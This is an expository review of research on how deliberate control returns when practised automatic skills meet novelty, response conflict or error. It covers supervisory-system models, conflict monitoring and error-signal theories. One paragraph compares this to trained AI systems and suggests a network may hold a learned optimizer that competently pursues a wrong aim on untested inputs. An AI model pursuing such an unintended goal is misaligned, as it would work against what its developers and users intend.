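# How deliberate control returns when automatic skills meet novelty, conflict or error

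## Automatic skill, deliberate control and the question of how one gives way to the other

A familiar situation triggers automatic processing, which runs with little or no deliberate attention. Deliberate control is slower and takes up attention. It guides action by a current goal and can override or replace an automatic response. Most everyday skills begin under deliberate control and become largely automatic with practice. But when the situation becomes unfamiliar, two responses compete, or an action goes wrong, people often slow down and think about what they are doing again. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied this return of control for about half a century and still disagree about how it works.

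*Switching from automatic to controlled behavior* (Hikosaka and Isoda, 2010) describes a commuter who drives the same route every day, hardly notices the car speeding up or slowing down, and then sees congestion ahead and has perhaps a second to choose another route. Suppose that a barrier closes the road. If the driver doesn't know where the side streets lead, the problem is novelty, because no stored response fits the situation. If she knows a good detour but her hands are already turning the wheel toward the usual road, the problem is response conflict, the simultaneous activation of responses that cannot both be carried out. Psychologists call the habitual turn the prepotent response, meaning the one that practice or habit makes strongest in a given situation. If she overlooks the warning sign, turns as usual and ends up facing the barrier, the problem is error, because the response she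 made has failed.

A closed road can present a driver with novelty, conflict and error within a few seconds, but they differ in when the driver can act on them. Hikosaka and Isoda separate "retroactive" switching, which follows a failure, from "proactive" switching, which follows a cue that the context has changed. In a dangerous setting, even one failure may be too many. A cue lets the driver switch before failing, but only if the driver has already learned what it means.

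### Telling automatic from controlled

Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, a review of the field, describes automatic behaviour as rapid, effortless, overlearned and obligatory once its stimulus appears, and controlled behaviour as slow, deliberative and dependent on goals and context. Researchers test for the difference by timing the response and by adding a second task, such as holding digits in memory, to see whether performance suffers. Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, note that cognitive psychologists often define "automatic" simply as the absence of interference from a second task. Researchers also ask whether the process depends on intention. Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, separates this into two questions, whether the process needs a goal to start it and whether a goal to stop it has any effect.

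These tests do not always give the same result. Norman and Shallice mention people who walk along flat, safe ground without any awareness of walking, and athletes who attend to the opponent while remaining fully aware of hitting the ball. Both performances are automatic in some sense, but only the athletes are aware of what they are doing. Moors reviews experiments in which the criteria conflict more sharply. In some of them, a stop signal too faint or brief to see consciously still made people stop or respond late. Stopping a response is one of the clearest cases of control that can be studied in a laboratory, yet here it happened without awareness of the signal.

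Moors concludes that automaticity is a matter of degree, so it makes sense to ask whether one process is more automatic than another. Comparing them on a single criterion can still mislead. For example, one process may need less attention than another only because its stimulus was stronger.

In *On Automaticity and Control*, the philosopher Wayne Wu proposes a different remedy, which is to stop calling whole actions automatic or controlled. He defines a process as controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and automatic with respect to every other feature. When someone reaches for a particular cup, the choice of cup is controlled, while the grip, the acceleration of the arm and the sequence of joint rotations are automatic. By this definition, it is usually an exaggeration to say that the commuter is "driving on autopilot", since she still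 intends to get to work. In reply, Joshua Shepherd raised, without endorsing it, the difficulty that one might regard skilled action, including its automatic parts, as the clearest example of control.

Part of the difficulty is that "control" has more than one meaning. Badre points out that a goalkeeper's trained save is controlled in the engineering sense, because the sight of the ball reliably steers the response. Deliberate control is narrower, and lets a person respond differently to the same stimulus because the goal has changed.

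### How practice makes a response automatic

Some automatic responses, such as pulling a hand off a hot stove, need no practice. Others are learned, and the classic evidence for these comes from search experiments that Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) reported in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*. On each trial, a person memorised up to four characters and then looked for any of them in 20 displays shown in rapid succession.

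Performance depended on whether a character kept the same role from trial to trial. Under "consistent mapping" it did. A person might look for 7, 4, 8 and 1 among letters, then for 2, 5, 8 and 3, and a digit always called for a response. Under "varied mapping" the roles changed, so D might be a target on one trial and something to ignore on the next. No fixed response to D could be right, so practice had no stable response to strengthen. In the varied condition performance fell sharply as people had more characters to remember or inspect, as one would expect if they were comparing items one by one. In the consistent condition the number of characters made almost no difference.

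Digits and letters are categories that everyone already knows, so Shiffrin and Schneider repeated the consistent condition with consonants only. Four new participants always searched for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. With each display lasting 200 milliseconds, their detection rate rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent over 1,500 trials. They reported laboriously rehearsing the target letters for roughly the first 600 trials and only glancing at them later. After a further 600 trials at 120 milliseconds per display, they detected about 82 per cent of targets. Shiffrin and Schneider estimated that deliberate search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to reach that level.

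Then the experimenters swapped the two sets, so that the old targets became distractors, and told the participants so. Detection fell below its level before any practice. It took about 2,100 trials to return to 90 per cent, compared with about 900 the first time. The participants said that they had gone back to rehearsing. So deliberate search apparently returned, but the old target letters now drew attention, and the search worked less well than a beginner's. The evidence that the old habit persisted is much firmer than the evidence for what replaced it, which rests largely on four people's accounts.

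Psychologists also disagree about what practice changes, and Moors sets out two proposals. Gordon Logan proposes that a person who has worked out the same answer often enough begins to retrieve it from memory in one step instead of calculating it, as a child does after memorising that 7 times 8 is 56. John Anderson proposes that repetition can also strengthen the procedure itself, so that it runs more readily even on new material, as when a child becomes quick at long multiplication.

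### Two tasks that set responses against each other

To study conflict, experimenters need a task that reliably provokes the wrong response. *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (Stroop, 1935) describes one that is still used, now called the Stroop task. In one trial, the word "red" appears in blue ink and the person has to name the ink colour. Reading is so practised that "red" is the prepotent, or dominant, response, and the person has to hold it back to say "blue".

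Stroop's 100 students took an average of 63.3 seconds to name the colours of 100 plain squares and 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of conflicting colour words, 74 per cent longer. A separate group of 70 took only 2.3 seconds longer to read 100 colour words in conflicting inks than in black, a difference Stroop considered unreliable. This asymmetry would be expected if reading is more automatic than naming colours. Practice can reduce the interference. When a further group practised naming the colours of conflicting words for eight days, their times fell by about a third.

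In the flanker task, the person responds only to the middle letter in a row, pressing one lever for H or K and another for S or C. When the row is SSSHSSS, the correct lever is the one for H, but the surrounding letters are assigned to the other lever, and the person responds more slowly than if they were Ks. The interference increases when the letters are closer together. Badre groups the flanker and Stroop tasks with others in which mismatched cues produce slower responses and more mistakes. The Stroop task, however, sets an instruction against a habit of many years, while both flanker responses follow rules that the participant learned at the start of the experiment.

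### The brain regions, and what each method can show

The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) and the pre-supplementary motor area (pre-SMA) recur in the evidence from the brain. The ACC lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, where the two hemispheres face each other, and is active during errors, conflict and surprising outcomes. The pre-SMA lies just above it and is active when a person must replace a habitual action with another. Hikosaka and Isoda link the ACC to switching after a failure and the pre-SMA to switching in response to a cue.

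The frontoparietal network is a set of regions toward the outer side of the frontal and parietal lobes that many kinds of demanding task recruit. Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues (2024), in *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, use a stricter set of ten regions in each hemisphere, called the core "multiple-demand" regions. Earlier work identified these from scans of 449 people, because three different kinds of mental demand all raised activity there. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* lists several names for much the same territory, including "cognitive control network", and counts the pre-SMA and parts of the ACC as part of it. Prefrontal and cingulate activity usually falls with practice, and *Task-induced brain activity in aphasic stroke patients* describes the multiple-demand system as minimally engaged in overlearned tasks but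 engaged by new problems and by changes that make a habitual response unsuitable.

The strength of such evidence depends on the imaging method. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. It covers the whole brain and can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but the blood response takes seconds, while the decision to abandon a habit takes a fraction of a second. Positron emission tomography (PET) tracks a radioactive tracer and typically averages over about a minute, so it can compare a practised task with an unpractised one but not one trial with the next. Neither method alone can show that activity in a region caused the change in behaviour.

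Electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, has the opposite strengths. It can time a signal to the millisecond, but the signal's source must be inferred. The best-known example is the error negativity, a voltage dip that peaks about 80 to 100 milliseconds after a mistake. *Motor oscillations reveal new correlates of error processing in the human brain* reports that source analyses trace it to the ACC and the supplementary motor region, including the pre-SMA. Electrodes inside the human brain can locate signals more directly. According to *On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN*, they pick up error signals in both places, earlier in the supplementary motor region than in the ACC.

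Recordings from single neurons show both when and where activity occurs. Hikosaka and Isoda describe monkeys that had to look at whichever of two coloured targets matched a central cue. The cue kept its colour for up to ten trials, long enough for a habit to form, and then changed. When the monkeys switched correctly, many pre-SMA neurons became active before the habitual eye movement would have started. When they failed, the same neurons became active only after the eyes had gone the wrong way. Electrically stimulating the area at the right moment raised the success rate, providing evidence of causation that recording alone cannot. However, such studies sample few cells, mostly in heavily trained animals, and their results may not apply to people. For instance, monkey frontal neurons often respond to particular combinations of task and stimulus, but Shashidhara and colleagues found only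 limited signs of this in human fMRI. The two species may differ, or fMRI may be unable to detect these responses.

Much of the work on conflict compares brain activity on high-conflict and low-conflict trials. People take longer on high-conflict trials, and medial frontal activity rises with response time. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects on EEG and fMRI brain signals* points out that the comparison therefore mixes the effects of conflict with those of response time. Extra activity on a high-conflict Stroop trial may reflect the conflict or only the additional time.

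### What is in dispute

There are four main views of how control comes back. The first is that a separate supervisory system intervenes when routine selection is inadequate. The second is that the performance itself generates a signal, such as conflict or error, that triggers more control. The third is that slower processing resumes because the fast route has failed to produce an answer in time, without any supervisor or monitor. Finally, some researchers reject the premise and argue that control never left the skilled performer. Researchers disagree about what signal brings control back, whether the control that practice displaced stayed available, and whether its return helps. Displaced control is "held in reserve" if routine performance leaves it unused but able to take over without new learning.

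A similar question arises about trained AI systems. Training adjusts a network until it does well on a certain range of inputs, which it may end up handling with quick, specialised responses. On an input outside that range, those responses may be all it has. Alternatively, it may also have kept a general ability to work out which option best serves some aim, unused while the routine works but available when it fails. Such a network would contain what researchers call a learned optimizer. A network with only specialised responses would misapply them, perhaps clumsily, whereas one with a learned optimizer could competently pursue an aim, possibly the wrong one, in a situation nobody had tested.

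## A supervisory system intervenes when routine selection is inadequate

Norman and Shallice explain skilled action with two mechanisms. Contention scheduling is an automatic competition among schemas, which are stored units of skilled action such as braking or changing gear. This competition selects every action, whether or not the person is paying attention. The supervisory attentional system has limited capacity and influences selection only indirectly, by making some schemas stronger competitors and others weaker. On this view, the automatic competition continues when deliberate control returns, and only its inputs change.

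### How schemas compete

A schema is dormant while it is stored in memory and doesn't affect what the person is doing. It becomes activated when something readies it for use and gives it an activation value, and selected when that value exceeds a threshold. A selected schema controls movements or internal operations such as mental arithmetic. It usually keeps control, even if its activation falls, until it reaches its goal, lacks something it needs or is actively switched off.

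Schemas form hierarchies. Selecting the schema for driving activates component schemas for steering, accelerating and overtaking, and these in turn activate smaller ones, such as signalling. This readies the components, but when each one runs depends on its trigger conditions, the circumstances that call for it. The better the current situation matches these conditions, the more activation the schema receives. For example, brake lights ahead add activation to the braking schema.

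Schemas that need the same limbs or mental resources also reduce each other's activation, a process called lateral inhibition. When a typist types "very", the fingers for "v", "e" and "y" can start moving together, but the schemas for "v" and "r" compete because they need the same finger. Lateral inhibition enlarges any difference in activation between competing schemas, so two incompatible ones rarely cross the threshold together. Norman and Shallice did not specify how strongly any two schemas inhibit each other.

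The supervisory system can only raise or lower these activation values, which return to normal when it stops. Motivation works the same way but more slowly. As evidence that attention biases selection without carrying it out, Norman and Shallice cite a 1978 experiment by McLean and Shulman. People directed attention to a possible signal and were then distracted, but some bias from the original attention remained. The experiment was about expecting a signal, so it only indirectly supports a claim about choosing actions.

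If attention is one input among several, a strong enough trigger should sometimes outweigh it. Norman and Shallice explain the Stroop effect this way. The printed word activates reading so strongly that reading intrudes even while the person attends to the ink's color.

The model also explains why practice reduces the need for attention. A beginner's schemas are small and their trigger conditions match real situations poorly, so the supervisory system has to boost each schema in turn. With practice, the schemas cover longer stretches of behaviour and their triggers fit better. Norman and Shallice point to a 1972 study by Allport, Antonis and Reynolds, in which pianists played while doing a second task. The only player who showed no interference was also the most competent. The others all met "moments of emergency", when they had to recover with keyboard techniques they had practised less.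 On this reading, the second task suffered because those moments drew on the supervisory system. The overall result doesn't rule out another explanation, that greater skill left the best pianist with more attention to spare throughout.

### A worked example of a capture error

Suppose a driver intends to stop at a pharmacy on her way home, which means turning at a junction where she usually goes straight. The numbers in the table are invented. A schema needs an activation above 50 to be selected, and its activation is reduced by half of its rival's total input, a simple form of lateral inhibition.

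| | Go straight home | Turn to the pharmacy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Input from the driving schema | 30 | 30 |
| Input from trigger conditions | 50 | 20 |
| Activation without supervision | 80 − 25 = 55 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Supervisory bias | −20 | +40 |
| Activation with supervision | 60 − 45 = 15 | 90 − 30 = 60 |

The junction matches the triggers for going straight on much better than those for turning. Without supervision, lateral inhibition widens the gap between the two schemas from 30 points to 45, and only the habitual schema, going straight on, crosses the threshold. With supervision, the turning schema reaches 60 and the habitual one drops to 15.

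Now suppose she starts thinking about work just before the junction. The bias disappears, the values return to 55 and 10, and she drives past the turning. Even a momentary lapse is enough, because the habitual schema stays in control once selected.

In what Norman and Shallice call a capture error, a more frequent action replaces an intended one that shares many of its features. In one of their examples, from the psychologist James Reason, a man went to the garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his gardening boots and jacket. In another, from William James, someone went to the bedroom to change for dinner and ended up undressed for bed. A related error occurs when a person briefly fails to hold an action back. One of the two researchers had decided not to take another bite of a very rich cake, but stopped attending to the decision for a moment and ate it.

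Reason also asked 35 people to keep diaries of actions that had not gone as planned. They reported an average of just under one slip a day each, according to *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities* (Cooper and Shallice, 2000). Their median rating of how distracted they had been at the time was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, as one would expect if another task had occupied the supervisory system. However, diaries include only the slips that their writers noticed, so they can't show how often distraction leads to undetected errors.

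### Where supervision is needed, and what it costs

Norman and Shallice list five kinds of situation in which contention scheduling alone is likely to lead to error:

- The person has to plan or make a decision, because no existing schema is enough to reach the goal.
- An action already in progress has gone wrong and needs troubleshooting.
- The action is poorly learned or contains a new sequence, so suitable schemas or triggers don't yet exist.
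- The action seems dangerous or technically difficult, so a wrong selection would be costly.
- The person has to overcome a strong habit or resist a temptation.

The list of situations that call for supervision comes mainly from introspection about which tasks seem to demand attention. It includes novelty, error and conflict with a habit, but danger can call for supervision even when none of these is present. A driver crossing an icy bridge may know the route, have no competing intention and have made no mistake. She still has reason to supervise her driving, because contention scheduling is somewhat variable and even a small chance of a wrong selection matters there.

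Troubleshooting is the closest the model comes to describing how a person replaces a failed routine with something more flexible. Norman and Shallice define it as applying planning and decision-making to an action already under way, after an unexpected error. One solution is to replace the failed component schema with a more general one. A driver's practised flick of the wrist may fail to put an unfamiliar car into third gear. She can then use a more general schema, such as "find the right position and move the lever there", which would work in many cars but takes more attention. Because a more general schema fits the situation less precisely and makes broader demands on the person's resources, it is more likely to need a boost from the supervisory system to be selected.

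This assumes that a more general schema is available. In Norman and Shallice's model, the supervisory system can also start building new schemas from existing ones, so the driver could be reviving a general method held in reserve or assembling a new one on the spot from stored parts. Norman and Shallice don't say which is more common.

Supervision is said to lead generally to better judgements than unguided selection, but it is too slow to manage rapid skilled movements well. Schemas that could otherwise have run in parallel must also receive attention one at a time. And because attention now provides more of the activation, the triggers have relatively less influence, so the action responds less finely to its surroundings. Together these effects make a practised action slow and uneven, which is one possible reason why attending to a skill can harm it.

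### Patients with frontal-lobe damage

If the supervisory system is a real part of the brain, damage to it should leave contention scheduling to run on its own. Norman and Shallice compared this prediction with reports of patients with prefrontal damage. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had already attributed similar functions to the prefrontal regions.

In the Wisconsin card-sorting test, a patient sorts cards by one dimension, such as colour, and must then switch to another, such as shape. Patients with frontal damage often perseverate, or keep sorting by the old dimension, even when the examiner tells them they are wrong. Perret found in 1974 that frontal patients were also the most impaired group on the Stroop test. Luria reported that such patients tend to skip the initial assessment of the situation when given a problem. These deficits correspond to error correction, overcoming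 habits and planning, all on the list of situations that need supervision.

Frontal patients are also unusually distractible, which looks like the opposite of perseverating. Norman and Shallice explain both by the loss of supervisory bias. When one schema is much more active than the rest, as the habitual one is in the driving example, nothing can inhibit it and the patient repeats it. When several schemas are about equally active, small changes in what the patient sees or hears can make a different one the most active, and the patient switches from one activity to another. Animals with prefrontal damage also show both problems.

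The model explains two apparently opposite symptoms with one mechanism, which counts in its favour. But Norman and Shallice were explaining symptoms that clinicians had already described, and they had no independent measure of how active a patient's schemas were. Without one, it's easy to infer a single dominant schema whenever a patient perseverates, and several equally active ones whenever a patient is distractible. A stricter test would first change the strength of the triggers, then check whether the same patient moved from one symptom to the other.

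### A simulation of routine action

Norman and Shallice described their model in words, so it was unclear whether the competition between schemas would produce orderly behaviour. Cooper and Shallice therefore wrote a computer simulation of contention scheduling, without a supervisory system, and had it make instant coffee from a breakfast tray with 13 objects on it. The program had 22 schemas, with activation values between 0 and 1 and a selection threshold of 0.6. Each schema received top-down influence from any selected schema above it, input from the objects on the tray, inhibition from its competitors, self-excitation and a little random noise. Once a schema was selected, the program also recorded which of its subgoals had been completed.

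In a typical run, the program completed the task in 12 actions, adding coffee, then sugar, then milk. The surroundings determined much of the order. For example, once the program had selected the schema for adding sugar from the bowl, the only possible next step was to pick up an implement. On other runs, it added the milk before the sugar or took the sugar from a packet.

The simulation also bore on a dispute about lapses. Myrna Schwartz and her colleagues had objected that the original model attributed errors in routine activities to a loss of supervision, although such activities supposedly needed none. Reason's man in the gardening boots, for example, had probably driven to work many times, so his intended action should have run without supervision. Schwartz proposed that such errors arise within the routine system, when higher schemas exert too little control over lower ones.

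To test this, Cooper and Shallice varied the balance between top-down influence and influence from the surroundings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ran the program 50 times at each step of 0.01. By the more detailed of their two scoring systems, behaviour was free of errors only when the balance was between 0.75 and 0.95. Below 0.35, where the surroundings dominated, the program mostly picked up and put down the same object repeatedly. Cooper and Shallice compare this with "utilisation behaviour", in which patients pick up and use objects unrelated to the task.

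Between about 0.60 and 0.75, the errors resembled those of HH, a patient with damage to the medial frontal lobes, whom Schwartz's team had filmed at 28 breakfasts. In both cases, performance varied widely between attempts, and many actions did not advance the current step. But HH often used the wrong object, and put oatmeal in his coffee mug nine times. None of the simulation's errors were scored as substitutions of this kind, although some began when it picked up the wrong packet and kept using it. Clearer substitutions were most common when a different change weakened the influence of schemas on object representations, so HH may have had two deficits.

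With too much self-excitation, the program sometimes made a capture error, such as drinking from the sugar bowl before the coffee was ready. Reducing self-excitation relative to lateral inhibition raised the average wait before the first action from 113 processing cycles to 1,439, but the rest of the task lengthened only from 390 to 445. Patients with Parkinson's disease are similarly slow to start a sequence but can often continue it at a fairly normal pace. The program's delay disappeared when it had to add the coffee first, because fewer schemas were competing at the start. Cooper and Shallice therefore predict that patients will also start faster when they have fewer options.

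This makes contention scheduling a more credible account of routine action, but the evidence has limits. Cooper and Shallice supplied the schemas, goals and ordering rules themselves, and the program learned nothing. The match with patients also depends on how errors are counted. Under the coarser scoring system, behaviour was roughly normal at any balance above 0.57, well below the point at which the detailed system no longer showed errors.

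The simulation's success in reproducing HH's errors also weakens part of the case for a supervisor. The program had no supervisory system, yet it perseverated and nearby objects triggered its actions when top-down influence was weak. Such symptoms in frontal patients are therefore not enough to show that a separate supervisor exists. The evidence for one has to come from what the simulation couldn't do. It couldn't detect that it was drinking from the sugar bowl, and Cooper and Shallice left error monitoring and correction to a supervisory system that they hadn't built.

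### What summons the supervisor

The list of five situations describes when supervision would help, but not how the supervisory system comes to act in them. Manly (1999) states more generally that supervision is required to construct new responses, and to modify or suppress the most activated schema when it is inappropriate to an overall goal. This is clearer, but something still has to compare that schema with the goal early enough to matter.

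Norman and Shallice assign monitoring to the supervisory system itself. If the system constantly monitors every action, routine performance is never unsupervised, and it becomes harder to explain why practised people can do two things at once without doing either worse. If it monitors only while engaged, it can't detect errors that occur while it's disengaged. Norman and Shallice seem to accept the second option for capture errors, since they attribute these errors to the absence of monitoring. Yet the man in the garage did notice his boots, and the model doesn't explain what brought his attention back.

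Following a suggestion by Roy D'Andrade, Norman and Shallice say that a willed act also depends on a "mandated decision", a conscious knowledge that the person is to attain a particular end. The supervisory system provides its bias only once such a decision exists, but they don't explain what produces the decision at the right moment. One later answer is that conflict between active responses is itself the signal.

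The lack of a trigger is part of a broader worry that the supervisor is just a name for whatever remains unexplained. Alan Allport had criticised theories of attention for relying on a general-purpose central processor of limited capacity. Norman and Shallice agreed with much of this criticism and tried to meet it by restricting their supervisor to biasing a competition between schemas that runs without it. But this restricts only the supervisor's output. To select which schemas to boost, it still has to monitor action, understand goals, make plans and start the construction of new schemas, and the 1980 report describes no mechanism for any of these.

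A more promising reply is to divide the supervisor into parts. Stuss and Alexander analysed the effects of frontal-lobe lesions and concluded that the data are better explained by a collection of attentional control processes, anatomically and functionally independent but interrelated, and do not support a single, undifferentiated supervisory system. If they are right, "frontal patients" is too broad a category for testing the model, since two patients may have lost different processes.

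Dividing the supervisory system into separate processes also makes it easier to state the problem of what triggers it. A process that detects errors could keep running during routine performance while the processes that plan or inhibit stay idle. The man in the garage would then need only a working error detector to recover from his lapse, and different situations could call on different processes through different signals. The division doesn't identify those signals, but it suggests where to look for them. If brain damage left a patient able to inhibit a habit but unaware of his mistakes, that would suggest a separate process for detecting errors.

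## Signals from the performance itself call for control

If one process detects trouble and another deals with it, a theory of control has to specify what the detecting process measures. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) complained that most theories explained what control does but not what triggers it. Control then remains a homunculus, a little person in the head who "just knows" when to step in. They wanted a theory to explain how people recruit control, adjust it during a task, and withdraw it when they no longer need it.

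Behaviour offers hints about how people recruit, adjust and withdraw control. In the Stroop task, interference is greater on the first one or two trials of a block than later, so people apparently recruit some control only after they have met the difficulty. They also adjust control during the task, becoming slower and more accurate after a mistake. As practice makes a task easier, control has to decrease at a rate that doesn't harm performance.

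Botvinick and his colleagues proposed that response conflict drives all these changes. Processes that run in parallel can interfere with each other, as Shaffer found in 1975 when people tried to type from dictation while reading a different text aloud. Both tasks suffered badly, presumably because the heard words and the printed words each activated speech as well as typing. Botvinick and his colleagues argued that if control serves partly to prevent such interference, then interference is evidence of too little control. A mechanism could detect it without any information about the task beyond the fact that two incompatible responses are active together.

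The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had suggested something similar by 1960. Soar, a computer model of problem solving from the 1980s, starts deliberate problem solving when it reaches an impasse, and one important kind is a clash between incompatible rules. Botvinick and colleagues interpreted conflict as the unstated trigger for control in Norman and Shallice's theory. They added a measure of conflict and simulated what happens when that measure controls the next response.

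### Conflict as a number

The simulations use networks of simple units whose activation rises and falls. Units for incompatible responses inhibit each other through connections with negative weights (lateral inhibition), and conflict occurs when units connected this way are active together.

Berlyne had listed three properties that a measure of conflict should have. It should rise with the activation of the competitors and with their number, and for a given amount of activation it should be greatest when the competitors are equally active. Botvinick and colleagues chose a quantity that the physicist John Hopfield had defined in 1982, the energy of a network. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect comparisons, it is

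E = −Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over every pair. The weight is negative for competing responses, so the minus sign makes their conflict positive.

Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick et al., 2001) uses a later version of the Stroop simulation, in which the weight between the two response units is −2. The energy is therefore twice the product of their activations. The activations below are invented.

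| "Blue" (correct) | "Red" (habitual) | Product | Energy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.62 |

The first four rows have the same total activation, and the energy is highest when the two responses share that activation equally. The last row is just as balanced as the one above it but has more than three times the energy, because both responses are strongly active. A third active response would also add to the conflict, since three units at 0.5 make three pairs whose products sum to 0.75.

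Botvinick and colleagues added this measure to three existing models of laboratory tasks without changing their original settings. In the Stroop model, energy was highest when the word named a different colour from the ink. In a model of word completion, the letters FI activated FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE at once, and energy stayed high until one word became dominant, whereas a complete word raised it only briefly. So conflict can occur without a strong habit to overcome, because a situation allows several responses and favours none.

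Conflict can therefore signal some kinds of novelty. In a 1994 study by Raichle and colleagues, people thought of a suitable verb for each noun on a list. After several rounds with the same list, their answers were well rehearsed and the task no longer produced detectable extra activity in the ACC. The activity returned when they were given a new list. On the conflict account, an unfamiliar noun suggests several verbs, but after rehearsal it suggests only one.

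The flanker model explains how conflict could reveal an error. In fast tasks, people make many mistakes because they respond before they have finished analysing the display. The analysis continues after they press the wrong key, and it activates the correct response while the wrong one is still active. Conflict therefore peaks just after a mistake, whereas on a difficult trial that ends correctly it peaks before the response. In 1999 Gehring and Fencsik recorded muscle activity in both hands during the flanker task and found that the two responses overlapped when people corrected their own errors. The model can detect an error from this late conflict without comparing the response with the right answer.

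### From conflict on one trial to control on the next

Botvinick and colleagues then connected the conflict measure to control, so that the conflict on one trial helps to set the strength of control on the next:

C(t+1) = λC(t) + (1 − λ)(αE(t) + β)

C(t) is the strength of control on trial t, and E(t) is the energy summed over that trial. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old control carries over. α sets how strongly conflict changes control, and β sets the level to which control drifts when there is no conflict.

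In the flanker simulation, C is the attention given to the central letter. It can be at most 3, and the two sides share the remaining 3 − C. The fitted values were λ = 0.5, α = 4.41 and β = 1.08. This example starts with C at 1.5 and uses two invented energies, 0.1 for an easy trial and 0.5 for a hard one.

- After the easy trial, C becomes 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (0.441 + 1.08) = 1.51. Each side gets about 0.74.
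- After the hard trial, C becomes 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (2.205 + 1.08) = 2.39. Each side gets about 0.30.

One hard trial therefore narrows attention on the next. The flanking letters interfere less if that trial is also hard, but matching flankers help less if it is easy. Gratton, Coles and Donchin reported this pattern in 1992, when they found that people became faster on mismatched displays and slower on matched ones after a mismatched display.

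The same equation also explains how control recedes without a separate decision to withdraw it. If conflict stayed at zero, C would drift toward β, which is 1.08. The sides would then get 0.96 each, so attention would spread almost evenly across the display.

In the Stroop simulation, conflict strengthens the unit for naming colours, and frequent conflicting words keep that unit strong. This matches the finding that people experience less interference when conflicting words are common. In a simulation of simple two-way choices, conflict instead makes both responses less ready, so the next response is slower and more accurate. Errors involve a lot of conflict and so lead to post-error slowing, the longer response time usually seen after a mistake. The model also predicts slowing after a correct response that was hard to reach, because conflict drives the adjustment even when there is no mistake.

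One equation fits three quite different findings, which is impressive, but the modellers had to choose what "more control" would mean in each task. They chose narrower attention in one, a stronger task unit in another and greater caution in the third, where α was negative. The amount of conflict alone does not determine which of these would help. The simulations also differed in how long past trials influenced control. With λ at 0.5, a trial's influence halves with each further trial, while at 0.95, the value used in the Stroop simulation, it takes between 13 and 14 trials to halve.

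The simulated loop changes control only on the next trial, a limit that matters more for a driver at a closed road. The loop explains why she would be more careful at the following junction, but not how she stops her hands in the middle of the habitual turn. For that, conflict would have to strengthen control within a fraction of a second, which these simulations don't include.

### Outcomes that are worse than expected

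In *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, Holroyd and Coles (2002) proposed a different signal, which occurs when events turn out worse than the person expected. They were trying to explain the error negativity, the voltage dip that follows a mistake, and drew on research into dopamine, a chemical that some neurons deep in the brain release widely across the frontal lobes.

In experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, a monkey learned to press a lever for a reward when a green light came on. At first, the reward set off a burst of activity in the monkey's dopamine neurons. After training, the burst came when the light appeared, and the expected reward produced none. If the experimenters then withheld the reward, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the time when it should have arrived. Their activity seemed to track changes in how well things were going compared with expectation,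 rather than pleasure itself.

Researchers had noticed that this resembles the temporal-difference error, a quantity used to train computer programs by reward:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward received now, V is the total reward expected from a point onward, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If a practised person earns one point for each correct key press and is right 90 per cent of the time, V is 0.9 before she responds. When she notices that she has hit the wrong key, V falls to zero, so δ = 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. When the screen confirms the mistake a second later, δ is zero, because she already expected nothing.

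If a person can't tell that she was wrong, the fall in dopamine activity comes with the feedback instead. In 1997, Miltner, Braun and Coles asked people to press a button when they thought one second had passed, and later showed them whether they had been close enough. Negative feedback produced an error negativity, although the response was already over. Holroyd and Coles concluded that the signal reflects the evaluation of an outcome, not the process that produced the mistake.

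They proposed that a drop in dopamine activity releases neurons in the ACC from inhibition, which produces the voltage dip at the scalp. The same drop trains the ACC, which in their account selects which of several "motor controllers" may direct movement. When one controller keeps producing worse-than-expected results, the ACC learns to select a better-suited one. Because this learning depends on failures, the switch may take several attempts.

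This account still has to explain how the brain recognises a bad result. Holroyd (2005) described simulations in which a monitor identifies states of the person and the surroundings that are associated with bad outcomes. It can use internal information about the response just made, as well as external feedback. However, the monitor depends on already having these associations, and a person in a new situation may not yet know which states are bad.

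### Predicted outcomes that fail to occur

*On the Comparison Between the Nc/CRN and the Ne/ERN* points out that mistakes are usually both bad and rare, so a signal that follows them could reflect either property. Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, built a model in which only surprise matters. In this model, the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the ACC, learns to predict each possible result of an action separately, and its main signal occurs when a predicted result fails to happen. They call this negative surprise because the predicted result is absent, whether that result would have been good or bad.

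For each possible outcome i, let Vᵢ be how strongly the person expects it, and let Oᵢ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Negative surprise is the sum of the expectations that exceed what happened:

negative surprise = Σ max(Vᵢ − Oᵢ, 0)

Suppose someone expects to be correct with a strength of 0.8 and wrong with a strength of 0.2. If she is correct, the only unmet expectation is the mistake, so the surprise is 0.2. If she is wrong, the surprise is 0.8. Surprise is therefore larger after a mistake, as an error signal would be. If the task is so hard that she fails 70 per cent of the time, and she expects this, a mistake gives a surprise of 0.3 and a correct response gives 0.7, so surprise is larger after success. Alexander and Brown obtained this reversal in their simulation. A signal for worse-than-expected outcomes wouldn't reverse, since an unexpected success is better than expected.

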